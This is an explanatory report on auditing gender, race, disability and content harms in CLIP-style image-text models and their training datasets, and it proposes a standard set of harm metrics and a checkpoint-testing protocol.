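Hirota and colleagues then edited the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender, and repeated the bias tests on five CLIP-type models. They measured skew in the search results with MaxSkew, as the FairDeDup experiment did.

| Edit | Change in the bias score |
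|---|---|
| Masking 10% of the objects | 3% to 22% |
| Slightly blurring the background | 4% to 43% |
| Slightly changing the brightness | under 3% |

The edits also changed which models looked least biased. Among the tested models that answer questions in words, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when some objects were hidden.

Blurring and masking produce unnatural pictures, which could affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to gender. Changing the brightness was also artificial but had little effect, which partly counters this objection. Brightness predicted gender poorly in three of the four sets, and in general the better a feature predicted gender, the more the score changed when Hirota and colleagues altered it.

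How serious this problem is depends on the claim. If an image search for "doctor" returns mostly men, its users see skewed results whether the model responded to faces or to office furniture. But an auditor who wants to claim that the model itself links doctors with men has to rule out the possibility that it was responding to the furniture.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a set of photographs free of such clues, and recommend reporting how much each bias score changes under their edits. They say, for example, that a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliable evidence of low bias than a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. This example is unconvincing because a 50% change would put the second gap between 0.015 and 0.045, and a 10% change would put the first between 0.045 and 0.055, so the second gap would never be larger than the first.

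They also suggest combining the two numbers:

$$\beta = \text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative change and $\alpha$ is a weight that the auditor chooses. In their example, the two models tie when $\alpha$ is 2. A smaller weight favours the second model and a larger one favours the first, so it is safer to report the bias score and its sensitivity separately.

Studio portraits remove the background problem, but few real photographs look like them. No single set of photographs can be both fully controlled and fully realistic, but a protocol can include both kinds and check whether their results agree.

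### Race and gender categories

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the two genders and four races in the Chicago portraits don't capture how people actually differ, but defend the portraits as a useful proxy. The portraits have no category for Middle Eastern people, the group most over-represented alongside crime words in LAION-400M, so the Chicago audit can't measure whether models associate them with crime.

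FairFace does have a Middle Eastern category. But race labels based on appearance contain errors. If a share $e$ of each of two equally large groups ends up in the other group at random, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

With $e$ at 15%, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14, so random mistakes make a model look fairer than it is.

The mistakes may not be random, though. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women, so the error is correlated with gender. Similarly, annotators might recognise someone as Black mainly when the person has very dark skin. If the model's stereotypes also depend on skin tone, the measured gap could be larger than the true one.

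Researchers can make the tests less crude by adding categories, recording skin tone separately, and letting people describe themselves in their own words. But race would still not be a fixed trait with a right answer for every face, and dividing the photographs into more categories leaves fewer in each, which makes the scores noisier.

### Test faces in the training data

A model may have been trained on the photographs that an auditor uses to test it. Birhane and colleagues didn't check for this. They cite research which found that models trained on LAION-400M can reveal the identity of people who appear in it fewer than 25 times.

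CLIP recognises some famous people. Agarwal and colleagues gave it photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and it picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000. When CLIP labels a politician "prisoner", the label may therefore come from news stories about that person instead of a stereotype about a group. A larger dataset is also more likely to contain any given face, which makes it harder to compare models trained on datasets of different sizes.

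Auditors can search LAION's public datasets for their test photographs and drop any matches. Only OpenAI and Google can do this for their private data. Taking new photographs avoids this contamination for existing models, but not for later ones once the pictures are online. *DeepBias* (2026) describes fixed bias tests as generally vulnerable to contamination and uninformative once models do well on them.

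### Errors in the hate classifier

The Hate Content Rate, the share of captions that a classifier flags as hateful, was about 0.3% in both LAION datasets. At such a low rate, even a very accurate classifier can produce a misleading figure. If it flagged three of every thousand harmless captions, the rate would be 0.3% even in a dataset with no hateful captions.

A classifier's errors mostly cancel out when auditors compare two datasets with the same mix of language. Dialects are a particular concern, because a classifier can mistake harmless words in a dialect it wasn't trained on for abuse. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of the captions in one dialect, and that dialect's share of the captions grows from 1% to 2%. The Hate Content Rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, roughly the whole increase between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the audit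 can't rule it out.

People could check the classifier by reading several hundred flagged captions from each dataset and counting how many are really hateful. Estimating how many hateful captions it misses is much harder, since they would be scattered among the 99.7% it didn't flag. Wallach and colleagues point out that the choice of readers also matters. Language experts are good at spotting patterns, members of the targeted groups know what demeans them, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. These readers will sometimes disagree, which limits how certain a classifier that imitates their judgement can be.

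### Whether different tests agree

If two tests measure the same bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests for it by comparing how 56 AI benchmarks rank the same models. It first excludes four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four whose results depended on the answer format.

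Bias tests for contrastive models often disagree. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) ranked the 29 models from Cherti and colleagues' scaling study by gender bias, defined as the gap between how well a model found the right captions for pictures of men and for pictures of women. It then repeated the ranking on five groups of similar pictures from the same test set.

| Group of pictures | Rank correlation with gender bias on the whole set |
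|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a group could have as few as 100 pictures, and a recall rate calculated from 50 men or 50 women can easily be off by ten points. Many published bias tests also have small groups, so their results can be unreliable for the same reason.

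Ghate and colleagues' tests of pleasant and unpleasant associations found opposite age biases in images and text. In the image-only tests, the models on average associated older people more closely with pleasant things. In the text-only tests, this association was stronger for younger people. The average age bias was close to zero partly because these opposite results cancelled out. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the older names in the text tests may be too rare for the models to have learned them well. If so, the text tests partly measure how common a name is.

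Better test items helped only a little. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant items with words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, the variance of the scores fell by 34% in the text tests but by less than 5% overall.

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried four recent bias tests on newer models that answer in words, and found that the models refused a large share of the questions, which leaves few answers to score. Contrastive models can't refuse because they always return a number, so scores from the two kinds of model are hard to compare.

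Accuracy tests also have weaknesses. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* acknowledges that OpenAI's researchers repeatedly consulted test results while developing CLIP, and that their "somewhat haphazardly assembled" collection of 27 datasets shaped the model's design. If imperfect validity were enough to reject a metric, developers would have to reject many of their accuracy scores too.

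### Automatic scores and human judgement

People's judgements offer another check on automatic scores. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tried to make the image generator Stable Diffusion depict five countries with fewer stereotypes. For each country, they asked at least five people who had lived there for captioned pictures, and used these to train the generator further in three ways. Then 51 participants from the five countries ranked images from the original and the three new versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

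| Generator | CLIP Score (higher is better) | Rank for cultural representation | Rank for matching the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 0.813 | 3.07 | 3.09 |
| First new version | 0.802 | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| Second new version | 0.800 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Third new version | 0.799 | 1.84 | 1.83 |

CLIP Score, which is based on the similarity between an image and its description, ranked the four generators in exactly the opposite order from the participants. This was true even for how well the image matched the description, which the score is supposed to measure. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP Score is unsuitable for judging cultural competence.

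The drop in CLIP Score was small, at 0.014, and there were only four generators, all closely related. The score is also for generated images, so the result doesn't show that the face audits are wrong. But it is a reason not to use a CLIP model to judge how well other systems represent cultures, since CLIP may have the same blind spots.

A second automatic score, which measures how far generated images are from a set of reference photographs, did agree with the participants when the references were pictures supplied by people from the five countries. It improved from 30.4 to 19.6 with those references but got slightly worse with MS-COCO photographs. Automatic scores can therefore work for this purpose if the people concerned help choose what counts as a good picture.

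*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar result for captions. It gave six models different sets of example captions to imitate, which changed their gender bias considerably. The average CLIP Score, between 25 and 35 on the scale used there, never moved by more than 0.67, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change in bias.

### Harm in use

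A test may be reliable for a model and still fail to predict the behavior of systems built from it. Ramos and colleagues took ten CLIP models with similar ImageNet accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same language model, and trained the combination to write captions and answer questions about pictures. None of the 28 correlations they calculated between bias in the original CLIP models and bias in the finished systems was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

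With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, if strong correlations were common, at least a few of the 28 should have been significant.

Ramos and colleagues suggest this happens because the language model stays fixed during training, so every CLIP model's output has to adapt to the same target. They measured how similarly the ten models represented a set of pictures, and the average similarity rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it. On this account, the differences in bias between the CLIP models largely disappear, and the bias of the finished system depends more on the language model and the later training data. The finished system can still be biased, but a test on the original CLIP model won't predict by how much.

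The explanation doesn't apply when software uses CLIP's scores directly, as in image search or sorting photographs by label. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied search without further training and, according to Ramos and colleagues, found that bias inside the models affects the results. For these uses, a harm test on a checkpoint measures nearly the same behaviour users will encounter. For a chatbot or captioning system built on CLIP, developers have to test the finished product too.

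## What a standard set of harm metrics would need to measure

No single score covers all the harms that researchers have found in image-text models and their training data. For example, a model that never labels anyone a criminal may still fail to recognise a stove in a poor household. A standard set of metrics needs to cover at least six quantities, five measured on the model and one on its training data.

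| Quantity | Usable test set | What it catches that ImageNet accuracy misses | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate: share of people given a demeaning label | Chicago portraits, FairFace | Insults, which are not among ImageNet's labels | Depends on the list of labels |
| Disparity: difference in that rate between groups, including combined groups such as older Black women | FairFace | Harm that falls mostly on one group | Is zero if a model harms every group equally |
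| Worst-group accuracy on ordinary tasks | FACET, CelebA, UrbanCars | Failures that an average hides | Needs a right answer, which insults don't have |
| Skew in neutral searches: who appears for "a smart person" | FairFace | Stereotypes in searches that mention no group | The fair mix of people is a matter of opinion |
| Coverage: accuracy by region, income, language and disability | Dollar Street, GeoDE, Crossmodal-3600, photographs taken by blind people | Poor service for people whose belongings are rare in ImageNet | Leaves out groups that nobody has collected pictures from |
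| Hateful, sexual or illegal content in the data | Random samples of the dataset, databases of known abuse images | Harm to the people pictured or described | Can't show what a model learns |

### How many people get harmful labels, and which people

Researchers have to decide which labels are harmful before they can count them. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* for the full list of ImageNet labels, which is much longer than the usual 1,000. For a photograph of a person, "face" and "people" count as correct. "Prison" and the names of animals, such as "gorilla" and "swine", count as harmful, while "beard" and "makeup" count as neither. The label "dog" is harmful for a cropped face but not for an everyday photograph, because the person may be holding one.

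For each group, they calculate the share of pictures for which at least one of the model's top five labels is harmful. They repeat this at several confidence thresholds, since software can discard labels with low confidence scores. A high enough threshold would remove every label, harmful or useful, so they also report how often the model gives a correct label.

Their only crime label is "prison", so the test is a weak measure of the most prominent harm in the audits of OpenCLIP. With a contrastive model, an auditor can enter "criminal" and "thief" as labels.

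The metrics need to measure disparity between combined groups, such as darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. An auditor who compares women with men, and then darker skin with lighter skin, can miss a problem that mainly affects darker-skinned women. Goyal and colleagues had models match a photograph of a face to the most similar faces in another collection. With the best model, about 95% of the matches had the same gender as the original for photographs of men and lighter-skinned women. The figure was 10 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women.

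Few test sets have enough labels for such comparisons. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured gave consent, received payment from Sony AI's data suppliers, and can withdraw their photographs at any time. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Combining these labels with skin tone divides the photographs into 1,234 groups.

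Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces, and found the largest gaps between groups defined by more than one attribute. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the median group has nine photographs, so one photograph changes its rate by 11 percentage points. The largest of many noisy gaps will also always look big. When they listed the best- and worst-served groups, they therefore included only groups of at least ten people and applied a strict significance test.

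Harm rate and disparity are misleading when reported separately. Suppose a developer tests four models on 1,000 photographs from each of two groups and counts how many people get a demeaning label:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Harm rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) | 4% | 4 | 3 |
| Model X | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Model Y | 70 (7%) | 0 (0%) | 3.5% | 7 | Infinite |
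| Model Z | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) | 2% | 2 | 3 |

A developer who looked only at disparity would choose X, which makes the groups' harm rates equal by raising both. Philosophers call this levelling down. Y has a lower overall harm rate than the current model, but all the harm falls on group A. Z lowers the harm rate for both groups but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If developers published the rate for every group, along with the number of photographs, readers could calculate all these measures.

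Levelling down also happens with real models. Al Sahili and colleagues applied the debiasing method Bias Prompts to ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en. In PATA's pictures of people in everyday scenes, gender skew on crime labels fell from 1.24 to 0.16 and race skew fell from 4.64 to 3.48. But the share of people given a crime label rose from 7% to 23%. If the pictures show equal numbers of women and men, the share rose from about 4% to 21% for one gender and from about 10% to 25% for the other.

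Some researchers set debiasing the stricter goal of closing gaps without making any group worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) is named after this goal.

### Worst-group accuracy and neutral searches

A gap in accuracy can also close because accuracy falls for the better-served group. Worst-group accuracy can't improve this way, since it rises only if every group does better than the worst group did before.

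*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* (2026) reports that, on FACET, an early CLIP design's accuracy at recognising occupations differed between women and men by 9.3 points on average, but by 48.9 points for the occupation with the largest difference.

Neutral searches, like the one for "a smart person" in the FairDeDup experiment, can reveal stereotypes even though they have no right answer. A system that returned random photographs would have almost no skew but would be useless, so the auditor also has to report how well the search works. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* reports that a debiasing method called CLIP-clip lowered skew from 13.3 to 10.0 on one set of pictures, but also lowered the share of searches with the right picture in the top five from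 71.4% to 65.6%.

Gender-neutral labels can reveal similar associations. Xiang and colleagues had CLIP match FHIBE photographs with 16 descriptions, some of which specified a gender. The probability of a gender-neutral description was 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", which suggests that CLIP treats men as the default.

CLIP also linked people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. Some of this could reflect where participants took their photographs, but CLIP recognised indoor scenes better when the person in the photograph was covered, so the person's presence contributed to the errors. This effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

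Measurements can't show what mix of people a search should return. For "a smart person", an equal split between women and men is a natural target. For "a nurse", some people would prefer an equal split, while others would prefer results that match the actual share of women among nurses.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Coverage tests mostly compare regions and incomes, and even these comparisons have gaps. The version of Dollar Street that Goyal and colleagues used has 289 households. Only three are high-income households in Africa, and none are low-income households in Europe, which makes the effects of region and income hard to separate. The dataset has about 53 pictures per household, and pictures from the same home look alike. Goyal and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy for each household and then average across households, so that a few homes with many pictures don't dominate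 the score.

Standard tests almost never include disabled users. Massiceti and colleagues studied blind and low-vision people, who may depend on image recognition more than anyone else. They used two datasets from assistive apps. ORBIT has 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects, filmed by 67 blind and low-vision people. VizWiz-Classification has 8,900 photographs that users of another app took to ask about what was in front of them.

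CLIP's accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ordinary web images, with gaps ranging from 6.7 to 22.8 points across models. Massiceti and colleagues attributed the gap to the objects in the pictures, the quality of the pictures and the words people use to describe the objects.

The objects include guide canes, Braille devices and gadgets that beep when a cup is full. Popular benchmarks have no labels for such things, so a model could fail on all of them without losing a point on ImageNet. In ORBIT, CLIP had to choose the right label from 20:

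| Test | Disability objects (%) | Everyday objects (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone, labels only | 41.8 | 58.9 | 17.1 |
| Object in a cluttered scene, labels only | 25.8 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| Object alone, with five example pictures per object | 86.2 | 88.3 | 2.1 |
| Object in a cluttered scene, with five example pictures per object | 54.5 | 69.1 | 14.6 |

Blind people can't check the picture on the screen, so their photographs are more often blurred, rotated or badly lit. In ORBIT, poor lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points and blur lowered it by 11. Blind people also often describe objects by how they feel, but CLIP was 7 points more accurate when the label gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave its material ("plastic cup").

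The captions help explain why larger datasets didn't close the gap for disability objects. Massiceti and colleagues counted mentions of ORBIT's objects in LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en and a large DataComp dataset. After adjusting for the number of search terms, they found that all three mentioned disability objects about 16 times less often than everyday ones. Between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, mentions of disability objects rose from 18,326 to 70,939, but the number of captions grew faster, so mentions per million captions fell from about 46 to 31. The rate for everyday objects fell by a similar proportion.

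Apparently, a billion pairs from the web don't teach a model what a guide cane is, but they do make it much easier to teach afterwards. Giving a model five example pictures of each object almost closed the gap for objects shown alone, but only if the model had trained on enough data. With training sets of under 100 million pairs, the remaining gap was 9 to 10 times larger than with over a billion.

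These failures also affect software built on CLIP. The image generator DALL-E 2, which uses CLIP, drew everyday objects correctly in 74 of 80 attempts but disability objects in only 18 of 80. When prompted for a guide cane, it drew an ordinary walking stick.

Comparable tests for disabilities other than blindness are hard to build. Sony AI asked FHIBE's participants about disabilities but, to protect their privacy, published only summary statistics. Outsiders therefore can't use FHIBE to test whether models work worse for disabled people. Massiceti and colleagues avoided this problem by using pictures that blind people had taken, which don't have to show or identify anyone.

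### Content of the training data

Testing a finished model can't reveal whether its training data contains images of child abuse or a private person's name beside a pornographic picture. Measuring these harms requires access to the dataset.

Two measurements are practical for datasets with billions of image-caption pairs. Dataset builders can run classifiers on random samples of captions and images, as Birhane and colleagues did for captions with the Hate Content Rate. They can also compare every image with databases of known abuse images. Sony AI did this for FHIBE even though its photographs came from paid volunteers. Staff also looked at every picture, which is feasible for 10,000 photographs but not for 2 billion.

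The Hate Content Rate would need to cover more kinds of hate and more languages to be a standard measure. Its classifier detects only misogyny and racism, so it may miss captions that mock disabled or gay people. Besides English, it handles Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, which together make up only about a sixth of LAION's separate multilingual dataset. Tracking the rate over time also creates pressure to filter more heavily, and Birhane and colleagues warn that careless filtering can erase marginalised languages and identities.

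### What existing suites cover

Several research groups have combined harm tests into suites. *VHELM* (2024), from Stanford and other institutions, is one of the broadest. It tests models on nine aspects, including bias, fairness, toxicity and the use of several languages. FHIBE is a set of photographs rather than a suite, so its column in this table covers the tests that Xiang and colleagues ran with it.

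| Quantity | Goyal and colleagues | *VHELM* | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | Animal labels and "prison" | Toxic answers to unsafe requests | Toxic answers to negative questions |
| Disparity | Gender, skin tone, age | Gender, race | Pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone and their combinations |
| Worst-group accuracy | By income and region | Compares groups | Yes, on eight tasks |
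| Neutral searches | No, only searches for similar faces | No, but neutral questions about occupations | No, but neutral labels and questions |
| Coverage | Region, income | Region, language, dialect, pictures taken by blind people | Region, but no published disability labels |
| Content of training data | No | No | No |

None of them covers the training data or measures skew in neutral text searches. They are also meant for different kinds of model, so their results are hard to combine.

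Goyal and colleagues designed their tests for any model that turns a picture into a vector, including models that were never trained on text. But the tests can miss harmful links between faces and words, which are the main concern with CLIP.

They tested the effect of data size by training the same model design on 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion Instagram photographs. With more data, the model gave fewer harmful labels and more correct ones. It also got better at recognising household objects, and the relative gains over an ordinary ImageNet classifier were largest for low-income homes.

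This is good evidence that scale can help, but it may not apply to crime labels in CLIP. The models it comes from were trained on photographs without captions, so a larger dataset could improve their visual recognition without teaching them which words people attach to which faces. A model trained the same way on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs gave about as few harmful labels as the best Instagram model, or fewer, so the kind of picture also mattered.

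*VHELM* covers only models that answer in words. In its bias test, models see a picture and a question such as whether the person is a dentist or a dental hygienist, and the correct answer is "unclear". This is a sensible test for stereotypes, but a model can also fail it because it can't follow instructions. In tests run in September 2024, the open models scored between 0% and 48.7%. Many of them ignored instructions to reply with a single option, so their low scores are partly due to poor instruction-following.

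Its toxicity test has a different weakness, which is that a model could get every answer right and still insult people. The test asks models whether an internet meme is hateful, which is a useful skill for content moderation. The best model was right 62.2% of the time.

*VHELM* also includes questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. It classifies them as a test of visual perception, so a low score would affect a model's perception rating rather than its fairness rating. On the fairness tests, the models showed no significant differences between regions or dialects, but *VHELM* cautions that existing benchmarks may not truly test fairness.

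Consent is FHIBE's main advantage over other sets of photographs. Of the 27 comparable datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, only four mention consent, and the makers of seven well-known ones have withdrawn them. Collecting photographs with consent is also expensive. Sony AI spent about $308,500 on collection and $450,000 on checks, legal work and software, which comes to about $74 per published photograph, excluding staff costs.

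The photographs in FHIBE are also easier for models than those in real use, because most of the people in them stand close to the camera and in the centre of the frame. On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web, so a good score on FHIBE is at most a minimum requirement.

Most of the newer suites are also for models that answer in words. *Melange* (2026) has 126,400 artificial images covering seven demographic categories. It presents the same scenarios both as text and as pictures. Across 23 models, switching from text to pictures lowered the fairness score by 0.291 on average, so a developer who tested only with text would overestimate how fair such a model is. The difference varied with model family, not only with scale.

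*DeepBias* criticises most existing tests for scoring only a model's first answer to a fixed question, and probes each model further for its own weaknesses. This is a good way to find problems, but fixed tests remain better for comparing models, because probing may give each model different questions. For contrastive models, Sarridis and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, but it covers only worst-group accuracy.

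### Different uses

Critics can object that harm depends on how people use a model, so nobody can measure it in advance. The label "gorilla" is helpful in a wildlife archive but appalling when applied to a person in a family album. A model's score for the word "criminal" does no damage in a product that never offers that word as a label. *VHELM* acknowledges that researchers still have to establish how its scores relate to real-world effects.

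The objection is correct about harm to people, but there is still a good reason to test. Developers release general-purpose models without knowing who will use them, and Goyal and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes early testing more important. Companies that build products on a model need to know about its weaknesses before they can fix them.

No single list of labels suits every use, so developers could publish the model's raw scores for each photograph and label. A photo library and a security company could then each calculate the harm rate for their own labels. Tests for particular uses, such as *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for high-stakes decisions, can supplement the general ones.

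### Communities that disagree about harm

A more fundamental objection is that people disagree about what counts as a good or harmful result. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023) argues that any metric for a model's quality reflects someone's values. A system with more users reaches more communities, whose ideas of quality are more likely to conflict. A score may therefore rise steadily with dataset size while the model gets worse by the standards of people who had no say in choosing the metric.

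Researchers found that annotators from different demographic groups disagreed about which texts are hateful. Others found that fairness in India depends heavily on caste and religion, which tests designed in the West leave out. FairFace has a single "Indian" category, so a disparity score based on it can't detect prejudice between castes.

Diaz and Madaio's argument is conceptual, and part of it applies poorly to benchmarks. They argue that the number of communities in the test data grows as the data grows. That is true of a product that gains users, but FairFace contains the same photographs whether a model was trained on 400 million pairs or 2 billion. They also cite an audit's finding that "criminal" labels for Black faces increased with dataset size, but this held for only one of the three designs in the audit.

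One of their suggestions is to judge a model by its result for the worst-served community, using that community's own standard. In symbols, the score is

$$\min_{g}\ \mu_g(U_g,\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $U_g$ is test data from community $g$, and $\mu_g$ is the metric that this community would choose. Ordinary worst-group accuracy uses the same metric for everyone. The difficulty is that a score of 0.7 on one community's metric and 0.6 on another's are comparable only if the communities agree on a common scale. Diaz and Madaio also recognise that some groups have toxic values, as LAION's hateful captions demonstrate, so a standard can't simply adopt every group's preferences.

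Disagreement between readers about what counts as hateful matters less when comparing two datasets than when judging one. Suppose two panels of readers from different communities check captions from a small and a large dataset. The first panel considers 0.30% of the small dataset's captions hateful and 0.36% of the large one's, while the second considers 0.20% and 0.24% hateful. The panels disagree about how much hate each dataset contains, but both find that the rate rose by a fifth. If one panel found an increase and the other a decrease, the researchers should publish both results instead of averaging them.

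Few people would defend a model that labels Black people as apes, or a dataset that contains images of child abuse. A standard set could start with harms like these and let communities add their own tests, which is close to the participatory approach that Diaz and Madaio recommend. Some vulnerable groups may not want anyone to collect data about them. For those groups, a blank entry is better than a score based on guesses about who belongs to them.

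### The problem with a total score

Combining harm metrics into a single number would hide the trade-offs they are supposed to reveal, though developers like a single number because it lets them rank models. *VHELM* ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on each test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of 22 models and GPT-4V tenth, even though GPT-4V was right 91.6% of the time on the bias test and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 61.4%. A win rate also ignores the size of a difference, so a narrow win on one test can cancel a large loss on another.

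Weighting the six quantities wouldn't solve this, because the weights would set how many points of accuracy for poor households make up for one more insult. A total score would also encourage developers to work on whichever part is easiest to improve. Goyal and colleagues warn that people may mistake any benchmark for a definition of fairness, and that their own small test sets would become unreliable if developers optimised for them.

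A developer can choose between models without combining the measurements into a total. They can set a limit for each quantity before seeing the results and reject every model that exceeds a limit. The limits are still value judgements, but other people can see and dispute them.

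## How to run harm metrics at checkpoints so that results can be compared

A limit on a harm rate works only if the rate means the same thing for every model. Existing audits used different lists of labels, and the models they compared also differed in training length, batch size and filtering. Someone who trains models on several dataset sizes can avoid most of these problems by settling the procedure beforehand:

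1. Draw random subsets of, say, 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion pairs from one pool, so that each subset includes the smaller ones. The web crawl and the filters are then the same at every size.
2. Train at least two model designs on every subset, since more data raised the "criminal" rate in one OpenCLIP design and lowered it in two others.
3. Test the final checkpoint of every run and about a dozen earlier ones.
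4. Train several copies of each model where the budget allows, changing only the order of the data and the starting weights.
5. Publish the photographs, the lists of labels and the sentence templates. Use more than one list and many templates.
6. Score every checkpoint on the same photographs, and save the similarity of each photograph to each label.
7. Report every group's rate with the number of photographs and a confidence interval.
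8. Plot each harm against dataset size, next to the curve for ImageNet accuracy.

Testing extra wordings takes very little compute, because the model has to process each photograph only once. Each new sentence is then encoded and compared with the saved image vectors. The published procedure should also include small technical settings such as image size. Birhane and colleagues shrank their portraits to 224 by 224 pixels for ViT-L/14, while Al Sahili and colleagues used 336 by 336.

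### Training runs that differ only in data

Changing the dataset size also changes either the number of passes over the data or the length of training. A developer can run one series with a fixed number of training samples seen and another with a fixed number of passes. If a harm rises with dataset size only in the second series, longer training is a more likely cause than the larger dataset.

The closest existing study to this protocol is *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, by Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025). They compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions, using 15 model configurations and up to 11 training lengths on public datasets. To limit repetition, they trained for at most 3 billion samples, or about two passes through datasets of 1.4 billion pairs.

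CLIP was more accurate than MaMMUT with little training compute, but less accurate with a lot. Comparing them at only one scale could therefore have led to choosing the wrong design. Harm curves may also cross or change direction, so the protocol uses four dataset sizes instead of two.

Nezhurina and colleagues measured only classification, retrieval and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). But they released all their models, including the intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers could run a face test on them without training any models.

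Batch size is hard to hold fixed across training runs of different lengths, because a batch size that suits a long run gives a short one too few weight updates. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for every run. A developer who does the same could publish the chosen values and retrain one model with a different batch size to check whether the harm rate changes.

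Checkpoints from the middle of an ordinary run are a poor substitute for shorter runs, because the learning rate hasn't yet fallen. A constant learning rate mostly removes this problem, so checkpoints from one long run can replace separate runs of each shorter length. Nezhurina and colleagues found that constant-rate runs led to the same conclusions about designs and datasets with 98% less computation, although a constant rate isn't the best setting for training. They did not test whether harm scores behave the same way under constant and falling learning rates. If a constant-rate run makes only one pass through the data, its checkpoints also show how harm changes with dataset size, because the checkpoint at 300 million samples has trained on a dataset of 300 million pairs.

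The harm curve needs a different formula from the accuracy curve, because the scaling law in that study assumes that error always falls as computation grows, while a harm rate can rise, fall or do both. Plotting the points and joining them is safer than fitting a curve. A developer who does fit one can fit it to the smaller models and check its predictions on the larger ones, as was done in the study. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples, the study's fitted law predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 79.6%, and the measured accuracy was 79.2%.

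### Precedents in language models

Researchers who study text-only models already have public checkpoints made for this kind of work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Half were trained on a public collection of English text, and half on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Within each half, every model saw the same text in the same order. The release includes 154 checkpoints per model and a tool for reconstructing the exact text each model had trained on by any given step.

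*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured gender bias throughout training runs of 143,000 steps, using checkpoints saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. A strong preference for male words appeared suddenly between about step 100 and step 1,000. The close spacing at the start mattered because ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have missed this change.

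van der Wal and colleagues also trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest models, with different starting weights and data order. The copies had similar accuracy but often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gender bias scores varied a lot between copies, which the researchers put down to unreliable bias tests rather than real differences between the models.

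Two of the fifty runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden loss spikes. The OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model that labelled 77% of Black men "criminal" also had a loss spike, so it may be an outlier too.

### Why one run per dataset size is not enough

Fairness scores can vary much more between training runs than accuracy does. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier 50 times to predict people's income from survey data. Its overall performance hardly changed from run to run, but the difference in error rates between women and men varied widely. Most of this variation came from the order of the training data and very little from the starting weights. Predictions were less certain for groups with fewer examples, so small changes in the model affected those groups more.

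The difference between women and men changed from one pass through the data to the next. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the variation between passes in a single run, instead of doing many runs, to save compute. This may work less well for CLIP. Their classifier had a single layer of 64 units and made 300 passes through its data, whereas a CLIP model makes far fewer and its learning rate falls towards the end of training. Its last few checkpoints probably resemble each other more than separate runs do.

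Suppose the "criminal" rate for a group has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs. With $k$ runs at each dataset size, the standard deviation of the difference between two sizes is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

That is 5.7 points for one run per size and 3.3 for three. A rise of 5 points could easily be chance with one run and is still inconclusive with three. Testing more faces wouldn't reduce this variation.

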